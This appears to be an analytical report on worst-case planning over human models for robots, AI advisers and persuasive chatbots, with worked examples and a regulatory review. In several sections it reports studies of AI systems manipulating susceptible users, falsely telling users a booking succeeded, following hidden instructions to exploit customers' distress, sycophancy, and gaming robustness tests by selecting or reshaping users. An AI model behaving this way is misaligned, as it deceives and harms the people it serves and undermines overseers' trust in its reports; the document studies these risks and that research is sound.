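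If the person instead expects carrying to be easy for the robot and suspects it of shirking, they wait for it to bring the rest, so only one plate arrives and the robot scores 0.8. A robot that averages over the two kinds of people will mislead them if it estimates that more than 80% are trusting. One that plans for the worst case compares that 0.8 with the 2.4 it would score by bringing all four plates, and brings them all. Losey and Sadigh didn't test a robot that hedges this way, but their payoffs imply that hedging would stop this robot from misleading people and double the person's score, provided its set of human models includes suspicious people. In their user study, a robot that treated people as trusting changed their behaviour and got them more involved in the task.

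### Robots among real people

Pandya and colleagues tested SLIDE only in simulation. Experiments with real people have mostly studied caution or influence, but not both. *Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2020) comes closest to combining them. Its robot moved among five people in a room and gave exponentially more weight to bad outcomes, as multiplier preferences do. When the robot's predictions ignored its own effect on people, it was unsafe without this weighting and too cautious with it. When its predictions took its planned path into account, it had no collisions with or without the weighting, and it performed best on average with it.

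As with SLIDE, caution reduced the robot's performance less when its human model was better. But five people in one room provide little evidence, and the robot was only trying to get past them. Similarly, the drone in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) only had to stay out of people's way. It circled 24 participants, one at a time, as they built a tower, and the researchers counted any approach within half a metre as a collision.

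Other researchers did set out to influence people, but protected against error in different ways. The robot in *RILI* (2022) trained on four kinds of simulated partner before it built block towers with real people, who didn't know which tower was its goal. Early trials had raised the concern that everyone would respond in much the same way, so the researchers asked participants to follow three different response patterns. This makes the study a weak test of how well such training handles natural differences in how people respond.

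Sagheb and colleagues' robots kept their influence over repeated encounters without planning for the worst human model. Their success is therefore better evidence for considering many models, including ones in which people adapt, than for robust planning.

The cooking robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* favours actions that suit many recipes, such as fetching a spoon, in case its guess about the meal is wrong. But it assumes that the person is making one of 30 listed meals and won't change their mind. Favouring these actions helps when the robot has picked the wrong meal from the list, but not when the meal isn't on it.

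### AI advisers that misjudge the people they advise

Some AI advisers influence people by choosing what information to show them. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses an adviser that picks which test results a doctor uses to predict a patient's risk. The doctor gives each result a weight, which may be wrong, and learns the right weight by using the test repeatedly. The adviser must choose between tests the doctor already weighs well and more informative ones the doctor has not yet learned to weigh.

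In one example, an adviser chooses which of three test results to show a doctor. The tests' true weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor gives them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Leaving out a test adds the square of its true weight to the expected squared error, and showing it adds the square of the difference between the doctor's weight and the true one. Test 1 is the most informative, but showing it adds 0.25, while leaving it out adds 0.09. For a single patient, the adviser should therefore show only tests 2 and 3, for a total error of 0.0925.

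Suppose the adviser underestimates the weight that the doctor gives test 1. Nothing changes until the estimate falls below 0.6. At 0.61 the adviser still leaves the test out, but at 0.59 it shows the test and the error jumps to 0.2525. Noti and colleagues show that misestimates generally do no harm until they change which tests look best. A designer who tried small misestimates and found them harmless could therefore miss that a slightly larger one does harm.

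Errors about the doctor matter less when the adviser plans for many patients. If a is the true weight of a test and h the doctor's initial weight, then showing the test every time is worth

a² / (1 − δ) − Φ(a − h)²

compared with never showing it. Here δ is how much the next patient counts relative to the present one. Φ measures how long the doctor's mistake lasts, again counting later patients for less. If δ is 0.9 and each use of a test halves the doctor's squared mistake, 1/(1 − δ) is 10 and Φ is about 1.8. Test 1 is then worth 0.45, so the adviser shows it.

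The adviser would make the same choice if it believed the doctor's weight was anywhere from 0 to 1, or that each use removed only a quarter of the squared mistake. But if it believed the test's true weight was 0.2 instead of 0.3, it would value the test at −0.25 and never show it. The doctor's learning makes the adviser's mistakes about the doctor fade, but doesn't correct its mistakes about the tests. The fading is reassuring only if the adviser wants people to learn the truth and its users do learn it from experience.

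Noti and colleagues assumed that the tests were unrelated. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) allows the results to be correlated, so a doctor who sees one result can guess at another. In its simulations with two tests, the adviser planned for 600 rounds with one wrong input. Performance was the lowest possible loss divided by the adviser's actual loss.

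Getting the doctor's speed of learning wrong by 50% lowered performance by only 1.5%. Errors about how the doctor fills in the result they haven't seen lowered performance the most, by 5.9% for a 20% error and 19.0% for a 50% error. A likely reason is that the speed of learning mainly affects when the adviser should switch tests, while the way the doctor fills in a missing result affects every prediction.

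Ignoring the correlation could reduce performance far more. When tests are unrelated, the adviser does best by always showing the same ones. When they are correlated, it may need to vary them first so that the doctor learns about each, then settle on a fixed choice. Guan and colleagues found that the best fixed choice achieved 93% of the possible performance at a correlation of 0.5, but only 53% at 0.99, where its loss was nearly twice the minimum. They also proved that there is no limit to how badly a fixed choice can do. Designers who allowed for a 50% error in every number could still miss this problem, because it comes from assuming that the tests are unrelated, and they may not know they have assumed it.

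The advisers in these studies planned as if their models were correct, so their losses are the most that hedging could have prevented. Those losses were almost nothing when the model was wrong about the speed of learning. Neither study involved real people.

### Assistants trained on simulated users

Chatbot developers can vary the simulated users they train on, hoping the chatbot will then cope with real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tests how well this works. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train several copies of one small language model, changing only the simulated user. The simplest simulator was a language model told to play a user. The second began each conversation with a real user's opening message, the third had randomly chosen personas with instructions such as "Be Impatient", and the fourth was a model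 retrained on real users' messages.

Next, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the simplest simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained original, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the retrained simulator won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the simplest simulator.

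The first assistant's training had appeared to go well, since it scored 88.5 out of 100 with its own simulator, against 68.5 for the original. But with a new simulator, fitted to other real conversations, it scored 73.0, while the assistant trained with the retrained simulator scored 82.8. The two had scored almost the same with the simplest simulator, so testing with that one would not have revealed the difference.

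More variety helped only somewhat. On a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations, each trained assistant competed against the original:

| Simulated user in training | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Language model playing a user | 55.4% |
| The same, with real opening messages | 59.9% |
| Language model with varied personas | 61.3% |
| Model retrained on real users' messages | 68.4% |

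The assistant trained with personas had a 51.0% win rate against the one whose simulator had real opening messages, effectively a tie. Using a larger model to play the personas didn't significantly help either, though a larger retrained simulator did. The personas may not have added enough of the ways real users differ. The study with people didn't include the persona-trained assistant, so its results come only from the benchmark and simulated conversations.

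Even the best of these assistants wasn't planning robustly, because it was rewarded in training for a high average score over simulated users, with no extra weight on those it served worst. The scores also measured its helpfulness, and nobody was trying to change the users' minds.

### The missing test in conversation

None of these experiments tests robust planning in a conversation meant to persuade someone. SLIDE hedges while it influences people but was tested only on simulated ones, and the writing assistants that real people used neither hedged nor tried to persuade. In all of these results, planners coped with people whose behaviour their models or training roughly covered, such as SLIDE's stubborn human, and did worse when the models or training left out something important. Hedging over a poorly chosen set of possible listeners would probably fail in the same way.

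Robots can also detect a collision easily, and can usually prevent one by pulling the arm back. A persuasive chatbot may never detect that it has misled someone, and saying nothing can also do harm.

Researchers could adapt Moore and colleagues' persuasion game for a direct test. They would fit several models of the listener to data from earlier players and build two persuaders that use those models to choose which facts to disclose. One would maximize the average effect across the models, and the other would maximize the worst-case effect. Both would play against new people. Researchers would record how often each persuader won, how many facts it disclosed and what the listeners believed afterwards. The results would show whether planning for the worst case changed the strength of the influence, its honesty, or both.

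## Whom does the hedging protect?

SLIDE's caution protected people from collisions with the robot arm but not from losing the object they wanted, because the game it solved counted only collisions as harm. Robust planning in general protects whichever objective the designers use to define the worst case, and a system that influences people may have an objective quite different from those people's own.

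### Two objectives, two worst cases

Let vᵢ be the planner's payoff in outcome i, as before, and let wᵢ measure how good that outcome is for the person. A designer who uses multiplier preferences can guard either one:

guarding the planner: choose π to maximise the minimum over p of [ Σ pᵢvᵢ + θ R(p‖q) ]

guarding the person: choose π to maximise the minimum over p of [ Σ pᵢwᵢ + θ R(p‖q) ]

An AI system can plan for a worst-case human model that makes bad outcomes more likely for the planner, or for one that makes them more likely for the person it influences. A company could truthfully describe either approach as planning robustly against errors in its human model. If the planner gains exactly what the person loses, the model that is worst for the planner is the most optimistic one for the person.

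Suppose the owner of the blood-pressure app starts using the pushy campaign to sell patients a premium subscription they don't need. The app still gets 10 if the campaign persuades the patient, −20 if the patient turns suspicious and leaves, and 5 from a neutral notice. For the patient, buying the subscription is worth −6, leaving is worth 0, and the notice is worth 2 because it clearly explains what the subscription costs and does.

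The app prepares for people who resist, but the people who most need protection are those who are unusually easy to sway. In the baseline model, 10% of patients turn suspicious. At θ = 10, that share rises to 69% in the app's worst-case model but falls to 6% in the patient's, where the other 94% buy. Similarly, the app that had to get even its least responsive patient past a threshold played everyone two minutes of explanation. If the explanation had been misleading, it would have misled the most responsive patients most.

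Economic theory also requires this choice to be explicit. Hansen and Sargent (2014) point out in *Three Types of Ambiguity* that a coherent model of several people facing uncertainty has to give each person a set of models, which may differ between people, and specify what each understands about the others' sets. A requirement to "plan robustly" does not specify the sets or what each person understands about the others'.

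The method also doesn't depend on a good purpose. *How to Make an Action Attractive* (2024) studies a policymaker who wants people to choose vaccination or retirement saving but doesn't know their beliefs or their attitude to risk. It identifies changes to the recommended option that can never make it less attractive relative to the alternative. The paper calls this "robust paternalism", and notes that a firm or political party might have the same goal. The robot in *RILI* likewise used its robustness to get people with different habits to build the tower it was rewarded for, in fewer than 35 interactions.

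### A campaign that arouses less suspicion

With only the pushy campaign and the notice to choose from, the app's caution helps the patient. At θ = 10 it sends the notice, and the patient's expected result rises from −5.4 to 2. Now suppose the app can also run a subtle campaign, which mentions the subscription in passing while giving ordinary health advice. It pays the app 7 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise, and a patient who buys still loses 6. The app's robust value for this campaign is

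−10 × log(0.95 × e^(−0.7) + 0.05) = 6.51

| | App's average | App's robust value (θ = 10) | Patient's average | Patient's robust value (θ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushy campaign | 7.00 | −0.68 | −5.40 | −5.54 |
| Subtle campaign | 6.65 | 6.51 | −5.70 | −5.77 |
| Neutral notice | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

An app that assumes its model is correct still picks the pushy campaign, by 7 to 6.65. The cautious app now picks the subtle one, and the patient's expected result falls from −5.4 to −5.7 because fewer patients notice that anything is wrong. The difference is small, but adding one option has turned caution from a large benefit to the patient into a slight harm.

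Very little caution is also enough to make the app switch to the subtle campaign, which happens once θ falls to about 120. Switching from the subtle campaign to the notice takes extreme caution, with θ below about 1.9. At that point, in the app's worst-case model, the subtle campaign fails with two thirds of patients.

The notice is best for the patient whether or not the app hedges, so an app that maximised the patient's average result would send it even if it trusted its model completely. An app that doesn't hedge would also send the notice if it counted each point of the patient's welfare as worth at least 0.27 of its own points. Hedging at θ = 10 lowers the required weight to about 0.20, which helps a little, but most of the protection here comes from changing the app's objective.

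The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that a subtle campaign that works 95% of the time isn't realistic for a chatbot that has to wait for a subject to come up. Their system deleted closing paragraphs that brought up basic income in a forced way, so avoiding suspicion meant less persuasion. But in an earlier test on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.101 three weeks later. Covert persuasion seems to work better when the person has already raised the subject, as people do when they ask what to buy.

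Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested advice of that kind on 233 people. Participants discussed hypothetical purchases or emotional problems with an adviser that was neutral, had a hidden aim of steering them toward a harmful option, or had that aim plus a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral adviser, 42.3% with the hidden aim alone, and 41.5% with the tactics added.

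In the financial scenarios, too, the tactics made no significant difference to how often people switched. But 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the adviser used the tactics, compared with 13.2% when it didn't. With about 39 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a system that guarded against suspicion would drop the tactics, keep the hidden aim and do about as much harm.

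### When both want the same outcome

In the original example, the app promoted tablets that patients needed. A patient who deleted the app lost the reminders, so the outcome it guarded against was bad for the patient as well as for the app's objective. When the planner and the person have the same objective, the two criteria are identical and hedging protects the person.

Computer scientists study this case as the assistance game. In the version in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), a person and an assistant take turns acting and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the person's preferences, which only the person knows and which may change from round to round. A mistaken human model therefore hurts the person directly. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), assistants helped simulated people build structures. The researchers trained assistants with eight human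 models and tested each assistant with all eight. Those trained on models of people as rational, or rational apart from random slips, performed worst. Planning for several kinds of builder would be a reasonable precaution here, and it would benefit the builder.

It is hard to ensure that the objective really is shared. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses the problem that designers write a reward with certain situations in mind and the system then meets others, such as a new kind of terrain. The system treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, works out which other objectives would also explain it, and avoids plans that would score badly under some of those objectives. This hedges against a wrong objective as well as a wrong model of the world. But the system tries to recover the designer's wishes, and doing that better doesn't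 help the patient if the designer wants to sell subscriptions.

### Which version of the person to protect

Including the person's welfare in the worst case raises another problem, because influence can change what people want. Suppose a patient who buys the subscription comes to believe in it and later rates the purchase at +3 instead of −6. By that rating, the subtle campaign is worth an average of 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 to the patient, more than the notice, which is worth 2. A robust planner that protected the patient's later satisfaction at θ = 10 would value the campaign at 2.83, so it would also choose the campaign.

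*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that each possible state of mind has its own reward function and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. In the main example, a system can expose a person called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob's present self rates the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the total of Bob's ratings as they come in will therefore influence him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. No plan is best for both selves, because Bob's present self would never want this influence and his influenced self always would.

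Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, as the person then judges it | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| The final self's judgement of everything that happened | Any influence is acceptable if the final self approves |
| The initial self's judgement | People can't outgrow their early preferences |
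| The judgement of the selves the person would have become without the system | The system can't help people improve their preferences beyond that |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how preferences develop | Often only inaction is allowed |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| The judgement of one self that the designers consider correct | Designers have to decide which self that is |
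| A plan that every possible self likes at least as much as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

An AI that serves a person's initial self still has a reason to influence them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves his initial self encourages him to become one, and he then hates the life it led him into.

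The last row of the table is the closest to robust planning. Carroll and colleagues call a plan unambiguously desirable if

(value of the plan to self s) − (value of inaction to self s) ≥ 0 for every possible self s

This is the same as requiring the smallest gain to be at least zero, so it works like a worst-case rule over the person's possible selves. The subtle campaign fails because the patient's present self expects to lose 5.7 from it. The notice passes if both selves find it at least somewhat useful. For Bob, only inaction passes. Inaction may also be hard to define for an app someone already relies on. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even designers who know exactly how people's preferences change will have to accept either a great deal of inaction or difficult judgements about which influence is legitimate.

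A planner that guards against low user ratings can still miss harm to users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in separate data from users who gave feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent personal messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying, for example, "it wasn't me".

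Another approach is to limit how much a system may change people, without deciding which preferences are best. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes bounds on how far and how fast preferences may move compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy, though the right baseline depends on culture and the person's stage of life. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests estimating these shifts before deployment with a model fitted to past users' behaviour, then keeping them within a range considered safe.

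Such an estimate depends on the human model, so hedging would be useful here, and it would protect the person. If a minute of explanation moves patients by 5 to 15 points and the limit is 10, an app that enforces the limit must stop after 40 seconds, because the most easily moved patient will have reached the limit by then. The threshold app used the same range of patients to justify two minutes of explanation.

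### Systems that find the easily swayed

A system can learn to treat susceptible people differently even if nobody tells it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, where the chatbot acted as a therapist, "gameable" users gave good ratings if it encouraged something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their described character and encourage the harmful behaviour, while behaving properly with everyone else. It did this even when the descriptions didn't say these users were gullible.

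Guarding against low ratings would probably have made this worse. The gameable users rate sound advice badly, so a chatbot that gave everyone sound advice would get its lowest ratings from them. In ordinary training they account for 2% of the average rating, but a planner that maximised the rating from its least satisfied group would focus on them first.

Planning robustly for users' welfare would have the opposite effect. Suppose a chatbot's manner has a value of 1 for 98% of users and −40 for the other 2%. The average is 0.18, so an ordinary planner that maximized only welfare would choose it over doing nothing. At θ = 10 its robust value is −6.8, so a robust planner would reject it.

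Williams and colleagues tried using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it also produced something like the subtle campaign. A booking assistant whose booking tool had failed learned to tell users falsely that it had booked their ticket. After filtering, it instead learned to talk users out of the trip. Adding ordinary safety training improved the therapy chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but did little to improve its behaviour. The users were all simulated, but the researchers consider the feedback plausible for at least some minorities of real users.

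Two years later, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a single instruction can be enough. The researchers asked 15 language models to advise customers on 540 everyday choices and recorded which option each model preferred. They then gave the model a hidden instruction to get the customer to choose the other option. In one case, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but when given it, the model cited the customer's money trouble as a reason to take the voucher.

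Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money trouble to do it. The nine open models exploited what customers told them 10.4 percentage points more often when customers said money was tight than when they said it was no issue. Anxiety raised the rate by 6.7 points. The models didn't exploit every weakness, since they used customers' disclosures against them slightly less often when customers said they didn't understand the subject than when they said they did. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, which shows that a capable model need not behave this way.

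Jiang and colleagues measured what the models wrote in reply to prepared customer messages, so their results don't show how many people would have taken the voucher. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds, in experiments on policy, finance and health in three countries.

Evidence from companion chatbots is more mixed. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 asked fewer probing questions of users at higher psychological risk, and offered more warmth and less advice to users who were attached to it. Replika, by contrast, gave attached users more advice about some problems. On both Replika and Character.AI, the subject of the conversation mattered more than who the user was.

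### Passing a robustness test without pushing less

If a robustness test measures only the planner's uncertainty, the planner can also pass by reducing that uncertainty in ways that are bad for the people it influences.

An app can become free to send a pushy campaign by trying it on more patients. Under the 10% detection-error rule, when the only options were the pushy campaign and the notice, an app that had tried the campaign on 20 patients had to send the notice, while one that had tried it on 200 could send the campaign. If the campaign sells a useless subscription, each extra trial leaves a patient an average of 7.4 points worse off than the notice would. The 180 extra trials add up to a loss of 1,332 points, after which the app can send the campaign to everyone.

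Experiments can also measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway, partly because a small user trial had gone well. It began withdrawing the update three days later. A larger trial with the same measures would probably have made the company more confident in the update.

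Another way is to select people whose responses are easy to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) notes that a recommender system can change who uses it as well as how they respond. Inflammatory content, for example, may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. In the example of the 1,000 patients, 200 can't stand being pushed and 800 never object. If the app can identify the 800 and send the campaign only to them, it earns 10 from each with no risk. The campaign's robust value is 10 at every θ, however cautious the app is, and each of the 800 loses 6.

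With a helpful system, the harm from selection falls on the people it leaves out. Simulators represent some groups less accurately than others, so a tutoring service could reduce its model errors by dropping the pupils its simulator fits worst, even though they might need tutoring most.

The planner can also make people more predictable. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) quotes a warning that a content-selection algorithm "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable", and suggests that more emotional users may click more predictably. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes the same incentive in recommender systems that optimize for engagement. Wang, Shih and colleagues deliberately created this incentive in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021). They rewarded a robot for getting its partner to settle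 on one strategy, which helped the robot do its own task in simulations of driving, communication and object handling.

Developers often train AI systems by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer and inferring their values from the answers. The inference needs a model of how people choose, and if that model is wrong, the system learns the wrong values. The clearest experiment with real people, reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people could learn to answer in the way the model assumes. Its purpose was benign, since it was meant to change only how people expressed their values, much as survey instructions explain what the questions mean.

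Participants learned the scoring rules of a delivery game and then compared pairs of short routes. One model assumes people prefer the route that scored more points along the way, and the other assumes they prefer the route with better decisions. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it under the first model, but under the second, buying the ticket was a mistake whatever the result.

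| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift toward "more points" | Shift toward "better decisions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant figure for each route | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Trained people to use the model | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Trained them in one game, tested them in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Significant but small | Not significant |

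In most conditions, the researchers could also recover the game's scoring rules more reliably from the answers, which is the method's purpose. One exception was the group trained to count points, whose answers gave worse results than the untrained group's. In a version of the game that involved chance, one reworded question significantly shifted people toward a model other than the intended one.

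The researchers had told participants what to value, so the experiment couldn't show whether such training changes people's own values. This limitation matters more for customers of a service that trains them without telling them than for paid raters who know they are learning a method. In both cases, the human model becomes more accurate because the people have changed. If the blood-pressure app taught its patients to act on every alert without thinking, its predictions would improve, its detection-error rule would allow less caution, and it could push them harder.

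## What would a requirement say, and could anyone check it?

A law that told developers only to "plan robustly" would let the subscription app's developer comply by protecting its own sales. To protect patients, the law would have to be more specific, starting with which systems it covers. A rule that covered only systems with an explicit human model could miss chatbots such as o3. Defining coverage by what is at stake makes more sense. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, suggests this approach in a framework for its examiners. It notes that a simple program with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting (OCC, 2026).

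The drafter also has to decide whose welfare to protect in the worst case, how to measure it, and what baseline to compare it with. A pushy app may look harmless compared with a pushier rival but harmful compared with a leaflet.

A requirement would also have to specify who chooses the set of human models. Developers could choose a set that their system will pass, but regulators know much less than developers about how users respond. In one compromise, the regulator could list the kinds of people the set must include, among them people who react against pressure and people who are very easily swayed, and the developer could estimate how each kind responds.

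Setting the amount of caution is harder. A law can't fix θ at 10, because θ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs. A limit based on detection error would require almost no caution from the largest services, because they have the most data. A cruder option is to require developers to plan as if harm were twice as common as they have measured. No theory supports the number two, but the rule is easy to understand, and the extra caution doesn't disappear as data accumulate.

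### Two sample rules

The first sample rule guards the planner's objective:

> **Planner rule.** An AI system that foreseeably influences people's decisions about health, money or relationships must choose the plan that best achieves its declared objective under the least favourable human model that the developer's data cannot reject.

The second guards the person:

> **Person rule.** An AI system that foreseeably influences people's decisions about health, money or relationships must score each plan by a published measure of their welfare, using whichever human model in a regulator-approved set gives the lowest score. It must then choose the plan with the highest score. The set must include models of people who are unusually easy to sway and of people who react against pressure. The developer must show measured effects on both groups.

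Suppose a companion chatbot earns money from the time people spend with it. When a user says goodnight, it can say goodnight back, hint that it will have news tomorrow, or plead with the user to stay. The table gives each reply's effect on the minutes the user spends with the chatbot next week and on the user's welfare.

| Chatbot's reply | Casual user (80%) | Easily annoyed user (10%) | User prone to dependence (10%) |
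|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight | 0 minutes, welfare 0 | 0 minutes, welfare 0 | 0 minutes, welfare 0 |
| Hint | +20 minutes, welfare 0 | +5 minutes, welfare 0 | +60 minutes, welfare −5 |
| Plea | +30 minutes, welfare −1 | −60 minutes, welfare −2 | +120 minutes, welfare −10 |

With no rule, the chatbot pleads, because pleading gains an average of 30 minutes. Under the planner rule, it uses the hint instead, because pleading drives easily annoyed users away. The switch also halves the harm to users prone to dependence, but only by accident. Under the person rule, the chatbot says goodnight.

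Both results depend on details that a developer would contest. If the published measure were users' own ratings, people who had grown dependent might rate the hint highly, and the chatbot could keep using it. If the set included users in a crisis, for whom an abrupt goodnight was dangerous, the chatbot would have to identify them, so the person rule could make developers collect more information about their users' weaknesses.

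Suppose a savings adviser has a customer who saves 4% of their pay and should save 12%, an increase of 8 points. The adviser's model set includes customers who make anywhere from half the recommended increase to all of it. Its declared objective is to get every customer to at least 12%. Under the planner rule, it has to get even the least responsive customer there, so it recommends an increase of 16 points. Customers who follow the advice in full end up saving 20%, and some will have to borrow to cover living costs.

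Suppose each point of saving too little costs the customer 1, and each point too much costs 3, because the customer borrows on a credit card. If the adviser recommends r points, the two worst outcomes are equally bad when

8 − 0.5r = 3(r − 8)

which gives an r of about 9.1. The person rule thus protects customers much better, with a largest loss of 3.4 instead of 24. But the adviser still recommends a figure it believes is wrong, because it expects people to do less than it recommends. Recommending the true figure of 8 would risk a loss of 4, which seems a small price for honest advice.

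The person rule also requires the set to include people who react against pressure. Suppose some customers cut their saving by a quarter of whatever increase the adviser recommends. Any recommendation then makes the worst result worse, so the adviser has to stay silent and leave everyone 8 points short. To avoid this, the drafter would have to exclude very rare reactions or let large benefits to most people outweigh small harms to a few.

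### What existing rules cover

No existing rule described here requires worst-case planning over human models. The closest ones differ in what they regulate and whether they are binding.

| Rule or practice | What it mainly concerns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Effects on people | Binding |
| EU AI Act, accuracy and robustness duties | The system's performance, which can include its human model | Postponed |
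| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Effects on people | Voluntary |
| AI companies' safety frameworks | Effects on people, where they cover manipulation | Company policy |
| US guidance on banks' models | The planner's model | Not enforceable |
| US framework for bank examiners on AI | Consequences of failure for the bank and its customers | Not enforceable |

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban covers a technique only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide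 turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation doesn't apply if nobody is likely to suffer significant harm, however poor the developer's human model is. A developer with an excellent model can still break it unintentionally. Under the non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban covers systems that learn manipulation from their training data or from human feedback, even if no human intended it. There is an exception for incidental manipulation if the company has taken appropriate precautions.

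The guidelines are less clear about which people count. Authorities should normally ask how a technique would affect an "average" member of the targeted group, a test borrowed from consumer law that requires no statistics. This is almost the opposite of considering the worst-affected listener. But if the manipulation is personalised or harms a vulnerable group, authorities may consider particular individuals instead. In one example, a well-being chatbot urges people to exercise without rest or water. The European Commission considers it enough that "certain users" would foreseeably follow the advice and be seriously harmed, and that the company took no adequate precautions.

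Another of its examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and so risks suicidal behaviour. The pleading chatbot could therefore fall under the ban if the harm were severe enough, while the hint about tomorrow's news probably wouldn't. The savings adviser could cause financial harm, which also counts, but a mistaken recommendation isn't necessarily manipulative or deceptive. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, and lawful persuasion falls outside them. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, so loneliness alone doesn't seem to qualify.

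Article 15 of the Act comes closer to regulating the planner's model. It requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust to errors, including those that arise when they interact with people. A system with a badly wrong model of people could breach that duty, but so could a system with any of many faults unrelated to influence, and a system that manipulated people reliably might comply. The high-risk list includes systems that score people's credit or recognise their emotions, but most companion chatbots and savings advisers would probably fall outside it. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

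Companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models can meet some of their duties under the Act by following a code drafted by independent experts whom the Commission appointed. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's chapter on safety and security. Georgetown University's CSET explains that companies must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Companies estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, then add safeguards and repeat both steps until the risk is acceptable. In their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs call the code a "voluntary tool", though the duties behind it are law.

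In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its own Preparedness Framework tracks, choosing to deal with it through its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

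### What banks learned about conservative models

Bank supervisors have more experience than AI regulators with firms that rely on uncertain models. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) encouraged banks to allow for model error by making their estimates more severe. But the supervisors warned that choosing an extreme point on a modelled distribution may not be cautious if the distribution is wrong. An AI planner that hedges across a badly chosen set of simulated users can fail in the same way. The supervisors wanted banks to define and measure any caution they claimed, and not to use it as an excuse to avoid improving a poor model.

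The supervisors also noticed that people who use a model rarely challenge it when its results favour them. A sales team, for example, is unlikely to complain that its chatbot overestimates how much customers like sales pitches. The supervisors therefore called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in its approval and have enough authority to get it changed.

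The comparison with banks is weaker on who bears the loss. The Federal Reserve and OCC reasoned that a bank should check its models carefully because the bank ultimately bears the risk. When a persuasive system relies on a wrong model of people, much of the loss may fall on those people, so the company has less reason to look for the error than a bank does.

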